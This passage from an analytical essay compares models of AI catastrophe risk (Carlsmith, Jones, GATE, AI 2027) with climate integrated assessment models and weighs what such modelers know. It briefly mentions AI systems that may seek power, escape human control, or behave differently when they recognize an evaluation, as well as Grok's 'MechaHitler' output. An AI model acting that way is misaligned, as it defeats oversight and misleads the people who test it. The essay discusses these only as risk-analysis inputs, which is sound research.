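Carlsmith's total is the only one of these outputs that is a probability of catastrophe. GATE forecasts growth and automation and leaves catastrophe out. The AI Futures dates affect Carlsmith's total through his claim that dangerous systems will be feasible by 2070. Someone who accepted those dates would give that claim a probability near 100 percent instead of 65, which would raise his original total from 5.1 to about 7.9 percent. The dates also suggest that there may be little time to make AI safe, but his calculation doesn't include that, so a reader would have to adjust the other probabilities by hand.

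Jones takes the probability of extinction as given and calculates the highest risk worth taking. This limit can be compared with Carlsmith's 7.9 percent if we treat a permanent loss of human power as being as bad as extinction. With 10 percent growth and a γ of 2, the limit is 5 percent, so a planner should not adopt the AI. With the γ of 1.5 used in DICE, the limit is 10 percent, so the planner should adopt it. If AI also halves mortality, the limit is at least 29 percent at either value of γ, and the planner should adopt the AI even if the true risk is three times Carlsmith's figure.

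## How far the climate precedent carries over to AI catastrophe

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who fear that AI will end the world whether they had "any actual mathematical model" of how it would happen (*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). He said that people who worry about Covid or climate change have many models, which critics can examine whether or not they like them. At least one model of AI catastrophe already existed. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster, and recommends them as guides to action even without probabilities. Carlsmith had also published his six-step estimate by then.

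Epoch AI went furthest in following the climate example when it built *GATE*. It argues for combining economics and computer science because economic growth pays for better AI and better AI speeds up growth, a feedback loop that economists and computer scientists can miss if they work separately.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI risk is much harder to model than climate risk. Climate analysts know which quantities to forecast, such as temperature, sea level and extinction rates, and have physical or ecological models for most of them, whereas nobody can even list the AI events that need probabilities, they argue. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, repeating the process as people think of new dangers. American insurers already do something similar.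 For a federal terrorism program, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. But underwriters can base such estimates on the known value of buildings, and they have no comparable starting point for a permanent loss of human control.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and mostly considers the use of AI for cyberattacks and for biological and other weapons. It recommends one practice from climate science, which is to run several models with different structures and compare or average the results. The averaging method it cites gives more weight to models that predict better. Weather forecasters can measure how well a model predicts every day, but nobody can measure this for AI catastrophes, so the weights would have to come from judgment.

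The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, warns in *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* that AI economics may follow climate economics in serving a policy agenda chosen in advance. It criticizes a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of how to regulate transformative technologies. The danger is real wherever nobody can check a model's inputs, but it could serve either side. Depending on the inputs, Jones's equations can justify either abandoning AI or accepting a high risk of extinction.

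### The argument against the modelers

These comparisons mostly concern how to model AI. The climate precedent can also support an argument about what the modelers know. Nobody appears to have published this argument in this form, so readers should not take it as an accepted view.

1. The parts of a climate IAM are better tested than the parts of a model of AI catastrophe.
2. Even so, the unconditional answers of a climate IAM depend on inputs that no component expert can vouch for.
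3. So joining fields in a formal model gives nobody expertise on AI catastrophe.

The first premise is true of climate physics, but less clearly true of the rest of an IAM. Nobody has tested the damage function at 3 °C, whereas some parts of AI forecasts have already proved right or wrong. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Bio Anchors, researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast based on how much computing advanced AI would need. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she expected better software to increase the work a given chip can do by 30 percent a year, and the retrospective puts the true rate at 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies that work by about 4, and the second by more than 240.

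Researchers could therefore test this part of an AI model within a few years. But they tested only progress in ability, and the premise still holds for the inputs specific to catastrophe, such as whether a powerful system would seek power and whether people could stop it. If the risk of catastrophe is real, testing those inputs may also increase it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes five conditions that any model must meet to be informative about arguments for extinction, observes that gathering evidence typically requires building powerful AI.

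A defender of IAMs can respond to the second premise by arguing that an unconditional answer need not be precise. An economist who won't vouch for $53 a ton may still vouch for a figure above zero, which is enough to reject a rule that counts the harm as zero. Something similar may be possible for AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because any list of scenarios leaves some dangers out. They add that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank precautions in the same order.

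This objection is good but has limited use. A list of scenarios gives a lower bound on the risk only if the probabilities of the listed scenarios are not overestimated. The bound must also be high enough to affect a decision. In Jones's baseline model, the best level of safety spending is zero at a risk of 0.1 percent and about 8 percent of GDP at a risk of 0.5 percent. A government that knew only that the risk was above 0.1 percent would not know whether to spend a little or a great deal.

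The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion. It assumes that a question whose parts are less tested must be harder in every respect, but estimating a probability of catastrophe does not require all the inputs that make the social cost of carbon so hard to estimate. Carlsmith needed no discount rate and no dollar value for a lost forest. For the conclusion to follow, a critic has to add the premise that the probability of AI catastrophe also depends on inputs nobody can show to be reliable, such as Carlsmith's 40 percent chance that the damage would grow into a complete loss of control.

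With that premise added, the argument hardly depends on DICE. The climate case mainly suggests that the difficulty may last, since economists still dispute the damage function and the discount rate after more than thirty years. The conclusion is also too broad as stated, because someone can know a great deal about how the parts of a question fit together without knowing the answer.

### The argument for a limited expertise

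Defenders of the modelers can build on that kind of knowledge. Economists have made most of the following points about climate models, but applying them to AI is again a matter of argument.

1. A formal model forces its builder to make assumptions consistent with one another.
2. It shows which inputs matter most to the result.
3. Someone who knows the model well can say what would follow if its inputs were right.
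4. People who judge the question without a model need the same inputs, but leave them unstated.
5. So the builders of formal models have a real but limited expertise.

A consistent model can still be wrong about how its inputs are related. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an AI system has a 50 percent chance of managing each. The attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 percent of the time if a single underlying ability determines all five. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, and that modelers can rarely justify this, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the connections takes a lot of work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. A formal model does allow critics to find the assumption of independence and object to it.

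Cotra's forecast supports the second premise. She had said she was least sure about software progress, and that part of the forecast went most wrong. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist had also argued that her seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, although his main example wasn't software progress. But varying every input still can't reveal the importance of something the model omits. GATE contains no accidents, so someone could try every setting and never learn that accidents matter.

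The third premise requires a model without serious mistakes. Correcting the *AI 2027* timelines model moved one of its dates by more than two years, so for a while even its builders' conditional answers were wrong. A conditional answer also takes the model's equations for granted. "If these inputs are right, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent" describes the world only if a catastrophe would happen the way the model assumes. Climate scientists can check the equations that link emissions to temperature, so an expert on DICE knows something about the real climate as well as the model. Fewer people can check the steps in a model of AI catastrophe, so more of what its builder knows is about the model alone.

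Pindyck anticipated the fourth premise. He asked whether it would be better to make an expert's implicit model explicit, and replied that elaborate models only draw "a curtain around our lack of knowledge". But he was willing to use a simple model that anyone could follow, so he objected to complexity, not to writing assumptions down. He would probably accept Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies six probabilities, but might not accept the AI Futures model. Experts who judge without a model also sometimes use different evidence from what goes into one. A diplomat who doubts that two governments would agree to slow AI down may be thinking of particular negotiations that failed, and may have no probability in mind for a modeler to write down.

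Even if all four premises hold, a modeler's expertise is of little use to someone who mistakes it for knowledge of the answer. In *What to expect of integrated assessment models*, Schaumann (2023) argues that DICE is useful for investigating the effects of different assumptions, but that nobody should expect quantitative guidance from it. He would rather lower people's expectations than build a model that meets them, and he asks modelers to explain much more fully what each model is for and how to interpret its results. In slides for the same talk, Schaumann, Baehr and colleagues add that ordinary methods of evaluating models reach their limits with IAMs, partly because it is hard to separate description from values in them. A bare probability of AI catastrophe is easier to evaluate in this respect, because it is a factual claim that people with opposite values could in principle agree on.

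### Where the two cases differ

Climate modelers can build on tested physics. Calel and Stainforth, in *On the Physics of Three Integrated Assessment Models*, separated the physical assumptions in DICE, FUND and PAGE from the economic ones, which makes it easier to tell why the models disagree. The closest equivalent in AI is the relation between computing power and the abilities of AI systems. Researchers have measured this relation for years, but they have no theory comparable to the physics of radiative forcing that would predict how long the trend will continue. Even a perfect theory of the relation would not predict how people or AI systems would use those abilities.

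The cost-benefit models also have a common unit of loss, the dollar. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, uses two units. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. At the $10 million that American regulators assign to a life, 50 deaths equal $500 million, half the law's damage threshold. A loss of human control that killed nobody and destroyed nothing would meet neither test. A modeler doesn't need a common unit to estimate only the probability of extinction, because extinction is a single outcome, but does need one to compare the danger with the cost of avoiding it, as Jones does.

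Evidence from moderate cases is stronger for climate too. Economists can study deaths and harvests in a world that has already warmed by more than 1 °C, and extrapolate to 3 °C with some difficulty. Moderate AI harms also occur, but the workshop participants found the records hard to use. Developers tend to highlight successes rather than failures, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that the lack of precedent is a far greater problem in forecasting AI risk than in forecasting the effects of a new government program.

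Evidence about AI also goes out of date. In a 2024 RAND study that Carpenter and colleagues describe, teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and a language model made little difference to their plans. That result is weak evidence about the more capable systems available now, whereas a harvest that failed in a hot year remains evidence about heat. It is also unclear which way to extrapolate. More damage at 1 °C is a reason to expect more at 3 °C, but a serious AI accident could make a catastrophe less likely if it frightened people into taking precautions.

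The discount rate matters less when the harm may come soon. At the 3.9 percent used in DICE, $1,000 of harm in five years counts for $826 today, and at Stern's 1.4 percent it counts for $933, whereas the two values differ elevenfold for harm in a hundred years. Nordhaus and Stern could therefore have agreed fairly closely about an AI accident in 2031 whose effects were over within a year.

Extinction, however, is permanent. If every future year would have been as good as this one, losing them all is as bad as losing 100 years like this one at a pure rate of time preference of 1 percent, or 1,000 at 0.1 percent. The dispute about how to weigh future generations therefore matters as much here as it does for climate. It affects how much a society should sacrifice to prevent extinction, but not how likely extinction is.

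People's responses to forecasts complicate the modeling of AI catastrophe more than that of climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide traps the same heat whatever anyone predicts, and DICE handles governments' responses by fixing a policy and calculating what follows. With AI, almost every input can change once people see the result. Suppose a model gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, developers believe it and add safeguards, and the chance falls to 2 percent. The 10 percent was correct and useful as an estimate of the risk without those safeguards, but it is now wrong as an unconditional forecast. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, sometimes within a single attack, but most of the models that Jackson and colleagues reviewed represent only one moment. Participants in their workshop were concerned that AI systems may recognize an evaluation and so could behave differently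 during it, a problem that does not arise when scientists measure a glacier.

The AI Futures forecasters now handle the problem much as DICE does, by leaving possible slowdowns out of their forecast dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that guesses about slowdowns would make the dates less informative. Leaving slowdowns out makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If governments slowed AI development and the automated coder arrived in 2033, that date would neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 2028.

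### What the grading of *AI 2027* can score

The speed with which events test forecasts is the clearest advantage of the AI models. Nordhaus waited more than twenty years before he could compare his 1992 projections with the world of 2015. Lifland and Kokotajlo published AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) in February 2026, less than a year after the scenario itself. Their method has four steps:

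1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how AI will progress.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the account and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that a more detailed scenario is less likely to be right in every part, and that the forecasters accepted this to offer specific hypotheses. Some of their predictions were easy to check, but one missed detail is weak evidence against the forecasters, and the overall pace is a fairer test.

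| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecasters at AI Futures concluded that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. This figure depended on how they chose to combine the 15 individual predictions. A simple average gives 75 percent and the median is 84 percent, but seven of the predictions concerned computing power. The forecasters thought that gave one topic too much weight, so they averaged by category instead, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. This choice is reasonable, and they published the alternatives.

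The grade for METR's time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the forecasters had published by mistake. They also judged that progress was behind their forecast of how much AI speeds up research, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. AI Futures told a reader it wished for better measurements of this speedup.

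Some of the rise to 70 to 90 percent in the summer of 2026 may reflect a change in the set of predictions rather than faster progress. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters had dropped old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the original pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

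Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores would not settle when AI will match humans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about the timing, because one thinks benchmarks reveal less about it. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example.

Predictions about safety are even harder to grade. The scenario predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters could not decide whether this counted against the prediction, because the prediction excluded behavior that users had encouraged and users had partly prompted Grok. Another reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim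 that a system is aligned (that it pursues what its developers intend) until something goes wrong.

Two people could predict every benchmark score and revenue figure correctly and still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so grading those predictions would not settle the question. Carlsmith's six claims illustrate this. If events made his first two claims certain, so that everyone agreed that companies could build powerful planning systems and had strong incentives to do so, his other numbers would put the chance of catastrophe at 9.9 percent. A reader who lowered the two claims Carlsmith put at 40 percent to 10 percent each would get 0.6 percent, and one who raised them to 80 percent each would get 40 percent.
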